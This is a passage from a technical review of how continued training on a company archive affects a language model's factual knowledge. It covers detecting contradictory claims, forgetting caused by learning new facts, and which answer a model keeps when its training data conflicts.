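The invented facts are a bigger problem because a classifier could recognize them by their strange names, without detecting whether the model lacks the fact. One of them says that the mother tongue of the fictional Sylvan Myrthil is "Sylvan", a fictional language. Many new facts in a real archive, such as a job Novak held before joining Brennick, concern people and companies the model already knows. The contradictory facts were short false statements, whereas a real update is true and appears within a longer text. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards,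 with about 0.1 billion parameters.

A larger share of the classifier's contradiction flags would be wrong on an archive where contradictions are rare, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Suppose 2% of the claims are contradictory, the classifier is 94.7% accurate on every class, and its errors are split evenly between the other two classes. It would correctly flag 1.9% of all claims and wrongly flag 2.6%, so only about four in ten flags would be right. It could still serve as a first filter, since it needs two passes per statement instead of dozens of generated answers. But a trainer would first have to label examples for each base model, probably by asking it questions.

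### Contradictions inside the archive

The archive may also contradict itself, regardless of what the base model has stored. Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but finding contradictions means continuing to search, because another passage may refute it. Comparing every pair of claims is impractical because 100,000 claims form about 5 billion pairs. The usual solution is to retrieve the most relevant passages for each claim, perhaps 20, and have a language model check the claim against only those, which reduces the work to 2 million comparisons.

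Semnani and colleagues' system, CLAIRE, searches in up to ten steps, looks up people or things with similar names, and scores how likely each claim is to be inconsistent. They tested it on 478 hand-checked facts, 41% of which contradicted something else in Wikipedia. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of them correctly, compared with 59% for calling every fact consistent. Its AUC was 0.751, where 0.5 again means chance. A simpler system that retrieved passages and judged them in a single step did almost as well, with 69.0% accuracy and an AUC of 0.730. These results used GPT-4o, so current models can probably do better, but the error rate is too high for deleting documents automatically.

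A test on randomly chosen facts gives a better idea of what to expect from an archive. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 facts from Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of these as real inconsistencies. This gives an estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). The estimate is a minimum because nobody checked the other 656 facts for contradictions that CLAIRE missed.

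More than half of the inconsistencies in the hand-checked collection involved numbers, and many of those differed by only one unit. Some can be noticed only by doing arithmetic. For example, one article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age as 29 in 1936, but another says he was born in February 1902, which would make him 34. Other apparent contradictions are false. All the systems often confused people who shared a name, such as the gunmaker Jonathan Browning, born in 1805, and his son Jonathan Browning, born in 1859. They also mistook rounded figures and translated titles for contradictions.

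### Errors in the labels

Differences in wording can make a known fact look contradictory. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, then examined 100 answers that didn't match. Ninety were wrong, six gave the right answer in other words, and four differed from the reference in precision. One misjudged answer rarely matters, but models tend to repeat their wording. If the archive has "Ghent" and the model answers "Gent" 18 times, the fact would be wrongly classed as a strong contradiction under exact matching.

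Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, found similar problems when comparing Wikipedia's tables with Wikidata. The two sources call the same king "George II" and "George II of Great Britain". One dates the film *Chariots of Fire* to 1981, while the other lists separate release dates by country. They also give Dakar's elevation as 22 and 10 metres, a real disagreement that may come from measuring at different points. The trainer can handle spelling variants with simple rules, then have a language model judge whether the remaining pairs of answers could both be true.

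A model may also have stored a fact but fail to state it, which makes a known or contradictory fact look new. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tests for this directly, reports that leading models fail to recall 26–34% of facts when they answer directly, and 11–12% when they reason first. Most of GPT-5.2's errors involved facts it had stored. Less popular facts were harder to recall, and so were facts asked about in reverse. A trainer can therefore also ask the reverse question, "Which company does Colm Daly run?", and let the model reason before answering if it can. The check on SLiCK's Unknown class doesn't rule out this error, because the fine-tuned model might still have failed to state facts it had stored.

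Undated claims cause false contradictions too. A Wikipedia table dates the final episode of *Designated Survivor* to May 2018, while Wikidata gives June 2019. Wei and colleagues explain that the first date was right until the series returned for another season. Splitting a 2024 annual report into atomic facts can cause the same problem by separating Novak's title from the year. Keeping the date with each claim prevents this. The trainer can also include the date in the question, although that may change the model's answer. Some answers also depend on the country, as in Liu and Roth's example of asking which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first.

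### How many claims to check

Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model calls to classify their dataset. Checking by hand is slow too: the annotators Semnani and colleagues recruited took 6.5 minutes per fact on average. A trainer can start with a random sample, which is enough to estimate what share of the archive contradicts the base model. The standard formula for the sample size is

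n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

where p is the expected share, E is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 2.576 for 99%. Semnani and colleagues planned for the worst case, p = 0.5, with a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, which gives 664 claims. That margin would be far too wide for a share of about 3%, although their actual margin was narrower because the share turned out to be small. For 95% confidence, a trainer might need:

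| Expected share of contradictory claims | Margin (percentage points) | Claims to check | Model answers, at 20 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.5 | 1,522 | 30,440 |
| 3% | ±1 | 1,118 | 22,360 |
| 10% | ±2 | 865 | 17,300 |

A pilot sample of a few hundred claims can be used to estimate the share that are contradictory. If none of the n claims in the sample is contradictory, the upper 95% confidence limit on that share is roughly 3 ÷ n, so finding none in 300 claims suggests a share below 1%.

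The formula assumes that claims are independent, but nine claims from one passage share its author, date and mistakes. If the correlation between claims in a passage is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.8, from 1,118 to 2,013 claims. Taking one claim from each of many passages largely avoids the increase.

A larger sample does not correct wrong labels. To estimate the error rates, the trainer can check some flagged and some unflagged claims by hand, then calculate

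true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate).

Suppose the procedure detects 80% of contradictory claims and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If it flags 5% of the sample, the true share of contradictory claims is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Nearly six in ten of the flagged claims would be flagged wrongly.

A single average can also hide large differences between sources. Semnani and colleagues found inconsistencies about three times as often in Wikipedia's history articles as in its mathematics articles. Brennick's press releases about appointments probably contradict the base model more often than its pump manuals do, so the trainer should sample them separately. Even at 20 answers per claim, checking an archive of a million claims would take 20 million answers. It makes more sense to reserve full checks for the sources with the highest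 rates of contradiction and for facts that change often, such as who holds a post.

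## Why learning new facts makes a model wrong about old ones

Training a model on enough new facts makes it give wrong answers to other questions that it used to get right. This happens even though the new facts, such as the name of a small Brennick plant's manager, don't contradict anything the base model has stored.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, including some they had labelled Unknown using SLiCK, and then tested it on other questions. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than those that agreed with what it had stored. As it learned them, its errors about facts it had already stored rose in proportion to the number of Unknown examples learned. The errors also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

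### Forgetting follows the learning of new facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 questions that it reliably answered correctly and 8,000 that it never did. The questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in. They then tested the model on held-out questions about the same relations, which it had also answered reliably before this training. They use "hallucination" to mean factual forgetting.

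In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When the team left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. Both runs used the same style and the same relations, so the kind of text cannot explain the difference.

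Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended 11 to 12 points lower than when they trained on known facts only. Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had stored less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, which the small model got right with some prompts and not others, it fell from about 64% to 43%. But leaving out new facts did not protect the facts stored least firmly. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions started at about 16% and fell to 4–5% when the model trained on known facts alone, but only to about 14% when the data also contained unknown ones.

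Ordinary instruction data did less damage. After five passes through 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on 229 held-out questions was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points (about six questions) below where it started.

### Three explanations and a test

Fine-tuning may teach the model to answer without using the facts it has stored, because it rewards an answer to every question, including those for which the model has stored nothing. If so, any unknown facts should do about the same harm, whatever the names of their subjects.

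Limited capacity is another possible cause. If the weights can store only so many facts, new ones will replace old ones, and the losses should be widespread and grow with the number of facts added.

Interference is more selective. A model represents similar things by similar patterns of activation, so teaching it about one thing also changes its output for others like it. The model should therefore lose mostly facts about things that resemble those it is newly taught about.

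To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question wording, countries and training procedure. Using invented places also avoids a weakness of the first experiment, where SLiCK's Unknown class could include facts that contradict a stored answer.

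The team added between 1,000 and a million places, and the model learned all of them every time. Adding a million places with name-like labels lowered its score on real places it had known by 39 points, whereas random labels lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The answers made little difference, since when the team replaced the real countries with invented or random ones, the score still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like labels and by about 4 with a million random labels.

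The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. Before any training, they measured how closely the base model's representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Training on 10,000 places of each kind gave these results:

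| Label of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A general tendency to answer can't explain this, because the model was trained to answer just as often with random labels. It might have learned to guess only about things that look like places, but that explanation would still depend on similarity, as the interference account does.

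The results are also evidence against limited capacity as the cause here. Recording which of about 200 countries a place belongs to takes less than 8 bits, so a million places need under 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. Random labels also take as much storage as name-like ones, so capacity would not explain a difference between their results. Capacity could still matter for a small model and a very large archive, but this experiment did not come close to those conditions.

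Changes inside the model are also consistent with interference. The team compared each held-out place's middle-layer representation before and during training, measuring drift as one minus the cosine similarity. In both conditions, the representation drifted by about 5% while the model learned the format. The drift then stayed at that level with random labels but grew to about 11% with name-like labels.

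### How one new fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's factual recall as an associative memory, a matrix W that links subjects to answers. Their derivation has five steps.

1. The model turns each subject x into a vector k(x), its key. Each possible answer y has a vector u(y) of its own.
2. To store a fact, the memory adds the product of the answer's vector and the subject's key to W. All facts share the one matrix.
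3. To recall a fact, the model computes a score for every answer, s(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x), and gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were at right angles, each subject would retrieve only its own answer. Real keys overlap, so each subject also retrieves a little of what its neighbours stored.
4. Training on a new subject j with answer a raises the score of a and lowers each answer in proportion to the probability p(y) that the model currently gives it. This changes W by η × (u(a) − ū) k(j)ᵀ, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by those probabilities.
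5. Asking about an old subject h now gives different scores, because W has changed. The score of answer y for h moves by

η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(j) · k(h)].

The first bracket depends on the answers and sets the size of the change. The second is the overlap between the two subjects and determines how much of that change carries over to the old fact. The formula applies even when the new fact doesn't contradict the old one.

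Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores Italy at 1.0 and Greece at 0.6 when asked which country Milan is in, a margin of 0.4. It is then trained on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. Before this training, it gives Italy and Greece a probability of 50% each for Bergadena. If the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and η is 0.5, the training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers Italy's by the same amount.

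If the keys of Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Milan receives 70% of this change. Greece gains 0.175, Italy loses 0.175, and the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05. A second invented Greek place with the same overlap lowers the margin to −0.3, so the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, each new place would shrink the margin by only 0.025, and it would take 17 of them to change the answer.

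In a large dataset, the pushes go in many directions and partly cancel. Their net size grows with √S, where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and each new one. The chance of forgetting therefore rises with η√(S/d) ÷ m, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the old answer's margin over the next-best answer.

This matches several of the results. MaybeKnown facts presumably have smaller margins, and the model lost more of them. As the model learns a new fact, its prediction approaches the right answer, so u(a) − ū shrinks towards zero and the disturbance stops. The fall in held-out accuracy likewise levelled off. At 10,000 places, the four overlaps rank in the same order as the four losses.

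The theory predicts which datasets do more damage, but not how much they do. Its derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that keys stay fixed during training, but in the experiment countries repeated as answers and keys drifted. Even the predicted order can be wrong if the measured similarities are put directly into the formula to compare datasets of different sizes. For 10,000 name-like places, overlap times the square root of the number of facts is 0.71 × 100 = 71, and for a million random labels it is 0.45 × 1,000 = 450. The random labels should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. A likely reason is that all of a model's representations share a common component, which inflates the cosine similarity between unrelated things.

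Still, the comparison needs only the model's weights, so it can be done without the original training data. Someone training on the Brennick archive could measure how closely its unfamiliar plants, products and people resemble ones the model knows, and check the most similar known ones for forgetting first.

### When every fact of one type is new

An archive may contain new facts of only one kind. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens in that case. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, describes 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, which made them known to the model. They used 1,000 of the known people for later training and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000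 people in the dataset stayed unknown.

The team then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. In the baseline run, every question was about a known person. In each of four other runs, all the questions about one attribute used unknown people, while questions about the other three still used known people. Hallucination here means the drop in accuracy on the test people relative to the baseline.

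When the birth years were new, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on universities fell from 44.2% to 17.9%, and accuracy on the other two attributes also fell by more than half. When the model had trained on an attribute with known people, accuracy on that attribute fell by at most 3.2 points. On real questions drawn from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

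The mix of known and unknown facts within an attribute affected accuracy more than the overall share of unknown facts. When the researchers replaced some of an attribute's known questions with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown questions dominated. When they made the same replacement but deleted the remaining known questions, accuracy dropped sharply even with a few unknown facts. Deleting the known questions also gives the model less practice with that attribute, which could account for some of the drop. The same contrast appeared with real facts from Wikidata.

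For Brennick, the average share of new facts in the archive could therefore be misleading. The model might have stored half the claims but nothing about who manages any of the plants. According to this result, questions about plant managers elsewhere would then be the most likely to be answered wrongly. The trainer can find such cases by counting the known and new facts in the sorted sample separately for each type of question.

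### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They measured the attention on the person's name as the model began its answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. The more unknown facts an attribute contained, the less attention the name received and the lower the accuracy. Attention weights add up to one, so the rest of the question received more. A model that relies more on "What major did … study?" and less on the name will tend to give a plausible major for the wrong person.

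To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs during training. With the penalty, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further than without the penalty, even though accuracy was higher. Their explanation is that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty suppresses that increase too. The result is evidence that the attention layers contribute to the errors, but it does not show that attention to the name alone determines whether the answer is right.

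Zucchet and colleagues found no such shift in their experiments. Attention patterns barely changed while a model trained on new people and forgot old ones. They also reproduced the forgetting in a small network with one hidden layer and no attention, which mapped 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that a model forgot little when they trained only its attention layers, because it then learned almost none of the new facts.

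Changes in the feed-forward layers are therefore enough to cause forgetting. The two attention results may differ because the model in the Dang experiment had to switch from reading biographies to answering short questions, while the one in the Zucchet experiment kept reading biographies.

### Similar words or similar representations

The researchers also disagree about how errors spread. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?", then tested it on variants about known people. Some variants kept the meaning but changed most of the words, for example by asking whether the year belongs to "the category of odd values". Others changed the meaning by replacing a single word, "odd", with "even".

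| Test question compared with the trained one | Shared tokens | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6 |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8 |
| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6 |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9 |

Wording made a difference of 11 to 12 points, compared with only one or two for meaning. The team concludes that hallucination spreads through shared words, whereas Kaplan and colleagues attribute forgetting to overlapping representations.

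One experiment changed the wording around a name, while the other changed the name and kept the wording fixed. The series of invented places also doesn't separate the effect of shared words from that of similar representations, because each random piece added to a name both removed a shared token and lowered the similarity. Both results would follow if the key in the associative memory depended on the whole question, including its wording, but neither team tested this.

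*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of related meaning and shared words. It compares how well a model learns a group of concepts when trained on closely related concepts at the same time and when trained on distant ones. The related concepts interfered more, by 18.5 points. About 60% of that gap remained when the answers had no words in common. Shared answer words helped slightly, if anything. The experiment measures interference between concepts learned together, not the loss of old facts, but it shows that related meanings can interfere without shared words. Screening an archive only for names that look alike would miss such cases.

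### Confident answers about people the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues linked forgetting in language models to the answers they invent about unknown people. They trained a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 64,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. They tested the model's knowledge of each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

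Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each value was, for example how many people worked for each company. It then made no visible progress for a long time, while its attention layers formed the connections that link a name to an attribute. It learned facts about individuals only after that.

The team also tested the model throughout training on 16,000 people who never appeared in the training data. The best possible prediction for a stranger gives each value a probability equal to its overall frequency. The model's predictions matched this until it began to learn about individuals, then got worse because it gave confident wrong answers about strangers. It was less confident about strangers than about people in the training data, so a tester could detect some of the invented answers from their probabilities, but the probabilities for the two groups overlapped.

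This false confidence makes later training harder. When the researchers continued training the model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. More new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the eventual drop in performance but not the initial one.

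The associative-memory formula suggests one reason. If answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the correction u(a) − ū has a length of about 1 when the model spreads its probability over many answers, and about 1.4 when it is certain of a single wrong one. A confidently wrong model therefore starts with larger corrections, and each correction also affects neighbouring facts.

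A control run shows that introducing new people caused the collapse, not the additional training itself. In that run, the original population included 8,000 people who appeared often and 120,000 who appeared rarely, and the model recalled about half the facts for the rare group. Further training on the rare group raised that share to nearly 70% without a rapid loss elsewhere.

The timing was different in the Kaplan experiment, where held-out accuracy was still rising after about 1,000 steps and fell only as the model learned the unknown facts. That model was also learning to answer questions in a new format, and the gain from this could have hidden some early loss. It was also far larger and had learned from ordinary text. A trainer can't assume that stopping before the model learns the new facts will always avoid the damage.

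### Lost facts and hidden facts

A model can also recover facts it seemed to have forgotten. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model that learned two separate sets of facts and was then trained only on new facts. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and later declined slowly. The model never saw the old facts again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues noticed similar partial recoveries in some of their runs.

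The proposed mechanism is that training first shifts all the old representations as a group. The model temporarily can't retrieve the old facts, but they aren't erased, and the shift reverses once it has learned the new ones. If the old representations instead move relative to one another, the loss is lasting. Kaplan and colleagues measured this kind of rearrangement among the held-out places in their model, where accuracy fell and stayed low.

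The two studies differ on what determines the outcome. In the recovery experiment, changing only where the new answers lay turned a temporary loss into steady forgetting. In the experiment with invented places, the kind of answer made almost no difference. The recovery occurred in a controlled setting, so it would be risky to keep training a real model in the hope that its old facts will return.

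### From questions and answers to continued pretraining

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Gekhman and colleagues left open whether their result extends to continued pretraining. Dang and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They joined questions and answers from their biographies into long texts and trained the model to predict every token. They again made one attribute at a time entirely new, and put five solved examples before each test question. The table shows accuracy on an attribute, first when the training data covered it with known people and then when the data covered it with unknown people instead.

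| Continued pretraining | Birth year | Death year | Major | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting: batches of 16, up to 512 tokens each | 65.5% → 56.0% | 71.5% → 68.4% | 42.9% → 36.8% | 43.0% → 42.6% |
| Batches of 1 | 41.9% → 1.9% | 47.7% → 7.0% | 35.6% → 1.8% | 41.7% → 8.4% |
| Up to 32 tokens each | 47.7% → 8.1% | 52.2% → 11.4% | 52.0% → 2.7% | 43.9% → 16.2% |
| Ten times as much data | 81.7% → 13.0% | 84.3% → 19.1% | 54.5% → 1.3% | 66.4% → 1.4% |

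The original setting did little harm, but the other three almost erased the affected attribute. All three increase the number of weight updates, and the team suggests that this explains the difference. But with more updates, the model also learns more of the new facts, which drove forgetting in the Kaplan experiment, so the table doesn't show which factor was responsible. Smaller batches also make each update noisier, and they lowered accuracy even when all the people were known.

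The damage spread further in the longest run. When the universities were new, accuracy on majors fell from 54.5% to 33.3%, although the model had trained on majors with known people. A short trial run on part of an archive could therefore show little of the damage that the full run will do.

These texts were still lists of questions and answers. An archive of reports and press releases doesn't follow every question with an answer, so a model trained on it is less likely to learn to answer regardless of what it knows. Interference does not depend on the question-and-answer format, because next-token prediction on prose writes new facts into the same feed-forward layers. The Zucchet experiments are closer to such an archive, since their model was trained only on biographies and still lost old facts. But each biography stated six attributes of a new person, all of them new to the model. Brennick's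 reports would repeat many facts that the base model has stored, and most of their text would contain no new facts. The model would probably lose fewer old facts per token, but none of these experiments measures the difference.

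## Which answer survives when old and new data disagree

When the archive lists Colm Daly as Brennick's chief executive but the base model has stored Petra Novak, the model may still answer "Novak" after training, switch to "Daly", or give one name or the other depending on how the question is worded. It may also give neither, such as a third name or a remark that the chief executive runs the company. Researchers have tested how the outcome depends on how often each answer appears in the training text, how consistent the competing answer is, and the wording and dates in the question. They have tested the order of the training text much less.

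### How often each answer appears

Pham and colleagues wrote paired biographies of fictional people. The base models had stored nothing about these people, so neither version had an initial advantage. The team trained four models on a mix with one copy of each version, repeated many times. Afterwards, each model gave the second version for about half of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies (486 to 503).

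In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested facts that the base model had already stored. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France and the fastest animal. In each run, a fixed share of the text gave a plausible false answer instead, such as Marseille or the tiger. The passages imitated news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other styles.

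| Training text that gave the false answer | Questions on which the model then gave it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

In most runs, another 25–35% of the outputs matched neither answer. Roughly a third to a half were therefore correct in the 50% runs. The true answer was still more common than the false one, even though the new text mentioned both equally often, probably because the model had already learned the true answer in pretraining. These results are only loosely comparable with those for the biographies, because the two experiments used different models and scored the answers differently.

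A model's preference often stayed level over many checkpoints and then flipped within a few. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or at most about a million tokens. Common, concrete facts shifted further than specialised or time-specific ones, so a trainer can't assume that a fact is safe because it must have appeared often in the original training data.

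These percentages refer to the text about a disputed fact, not to a whole archive. The training data covered only the 52 facts, with several hundred passages on each, far more than most facts in an archive would get. Some of the "false" text was also arguably true. One item replaced "puck" with "ball" as the object that hockey players hit, and a few of its passages describe street hockey, which people play with a ball.

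For Brennick, the surviving answer probably depends on the ratio of passages naming Daly to passages naming Novak. That ratio may favour the outdated answer, because an archive with years of reports from Novak's time and a few months of articles about Daly would name Novak much more often.

### Whether training favours the true answer

Even when true and false answers are equally frequent, a model might prefer the true ones because they fit together better. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, every wrong solution contained its own random error. In another, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

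The usual way to score such an experiment is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This can make a model appear to favor correct answers when it doesn't. Suppose a problem has ten possible errors and the model can't predict which one appears in the corpus. If half the answers in its training data are correct and it reproduces that frequency, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, although right and wrong answers are equally likely overall.

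Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers].

A model without a preference scores 50%, however many errors are possible. These are the results for the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs in which the correct answer scored higher than one wrong answer | 87.4% |
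| Correct answer's share of probability against that one wrong answer | 77.6% |
| Correct answer's share against all possible wrong answers | 59.0% |

The preference is real but much smaller than the first two measures suggest. Three smaller models, from 3.5 to 26 million parameters, had shares below 50% on this corpus, yet they chose the correct answer in 72–89% of pairs. (Their low shares don't show a preference for errors, because small models also spread probability over answers that never appeared in training.)

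When the errors followed a consistent rule, the models showed no preference for correct answers. Across the four model sizes, they preferred the correct answer in 46.7–49.3% of comparisons between answers of equal length. Consistent errors in ordinary prose gave a similar result. In one corpus of Wikipedia paragraphs, every "France" was replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9–48.7% of pairs. Their preference depended instead on how often each rule appeared in the training data. On the mathematical problems, models preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

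The paper's title refers to an explanation that its results no longer support. A true rule compresses many answers into one short description, whereas random errors each need their own, so a model might learn the truth more readily because its description is shorter. An early version of the paper relied on an experiment with several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but only because the wrong answers' probability was split between the two rules. The correct answer's share against all wrong answers combined stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and now treats compression as the motivation for the work.

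The predictability of the errors fits the results better. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54.5–56.8% when the choice of error was random. It fell to 43.1–44.7% when a digit in the problem determined the error, so that the model could learn which one to expect. Even then, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the particular error in the corpus. One result doesn't fit this pattern. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer still had 55.6% when a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation.

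Errors in an archive may compete more strongly with the truth when they are consistent. Scattered misprints of the chief executive's name would divide their probability among many spellings, but one database error copied into fifty documents would compete as a single answer. This inference extends a result from small models learning arithmetic to a trained model learning names. Names can't be derived from a rule, so the advantage of truth over random error may be even smaller for them.

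### When the model has stored the newer answer but prefers the older one

A model that answers "Novak" may have failed to learn about Daly, or it may have learned his name and ranked it second. Hossain, Saha and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in four open-weight base models (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, 2026). They did not train the models further, so any conflict came from the original training data.

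The study collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each handover had an undated question, such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2022, who was the chief executive of this company?", with a year from the successor's term. The study compared the model's probabilities for the predecessor's and successor's names, averaged over tokens so that long and short names were comparable. A handover counted as a conflict if the predecessor's name was more probable without the date and the successor's name was more probable with it.

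A model could pass that test without knowing the successor if both names were very unlikely and the date happened to reverse their order. The team therefore kept a record only if, after the dated question, the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5% per token. This filter makes it more likely that the model had stored the name, although a long name with a predictable ending can pass more easily than a short one.

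The last two columns below cover all records, before the filter. The final column follows by subtraction from the published rates.

| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among them | Date moved preference to the newer name | Date moved preference to the older name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 2.4% | about 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 3.6% | about 1.6% |
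| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 6.0% | about 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 7.3% | about 2.8% |

To check that the newer names were available to the models, Hossain and colleagues tried a different date cue on the conflicts that had passed the filter. With "In 2022:" before the ordinary question, the models preferred the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts, compared with only 15–42% when they were instructed to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact. Giving an explicit year was much more effective, which is useful to know when testing whether a model has learned about Daly.

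The 61–81% applies only to cases the team had selected because another date cue already worked on them. Across all records, the models preferred the older name 53–54% of the time without a date, and adding one reversed only about 5–14% of those preferences. In the rest, the weights may not have contained the successor's name, or may have stored it too weakly for the date to bring it out.

Some of the conflicts may also be near-ties, where any change of wording could change the answer. For the smallest model, the date moved almost as many records towards the older name as towards the newer one. The evidence for a real effect of dates is stronger in Llama, where more than twice as many records moved in the right direction as in the wrong one. In another test, the researchers changed the models' internal activations instead of the question. Adding a shift calculated from the effect of dates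 reversed 29–62% of the conflicts, but a random shift of the same size reversed 18–31%.

Comparing the scores of two names also doesn't show what a model will write. When the models completed the question freely, the newer name appeared in at most 21% of a held-out set of conflicts, and in 1–15% with the date prefix. Many outputs were definitions, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models often continue a question this way if the prompt contains no solved examples, so the low figures partly reflect the format. Still, a trainer who scores only "Novak" and "Daly" could miss that the model would write neither name.

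### Why the trend is not a test of size

The conflict rate rises from the smallest of the four models to the largest, but they differ in training corpus, tokenizer and knowledge cutoff as well as size. Only the two Qwen models share a tokenizer, an architecture and training data, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The filter also selected different records for each model, so even the Qwen rates of 4.1% and 7.1% come from different sets of questions.

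Training cutoffs are another possible explanation. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Only Llama, which has a later cutoff, still had a substantial conflict rate for handovers from 2022 to 2024. A corpus that ends shortly after a handover contains few documents naming the successor, and one that ends before it contains none. A more recent corpus contains more of the newer answers, so it can produce more conflicts.

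The rates also depend on how strict the filter is. Llama's ranged from 8.7% to 13.9% as the threshold changed. The rates don't estimate how often users would get outdated answers, because every question was about a position whose holder had changed. Questions about heads of state had the highest rates, reaching 23.5% for Llama before filtering.

A trainer can't reuse a list of conflicting facts from another model. Of 1,287 records that were conflicts in at least one model, only six were conflicts in all four. An automatic conflict detector based on the model's activations did little better than chance, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.66. For now, the trainer has to look for conflicts by asking the model each important question both with and without a date.

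### Where the competing answers meet

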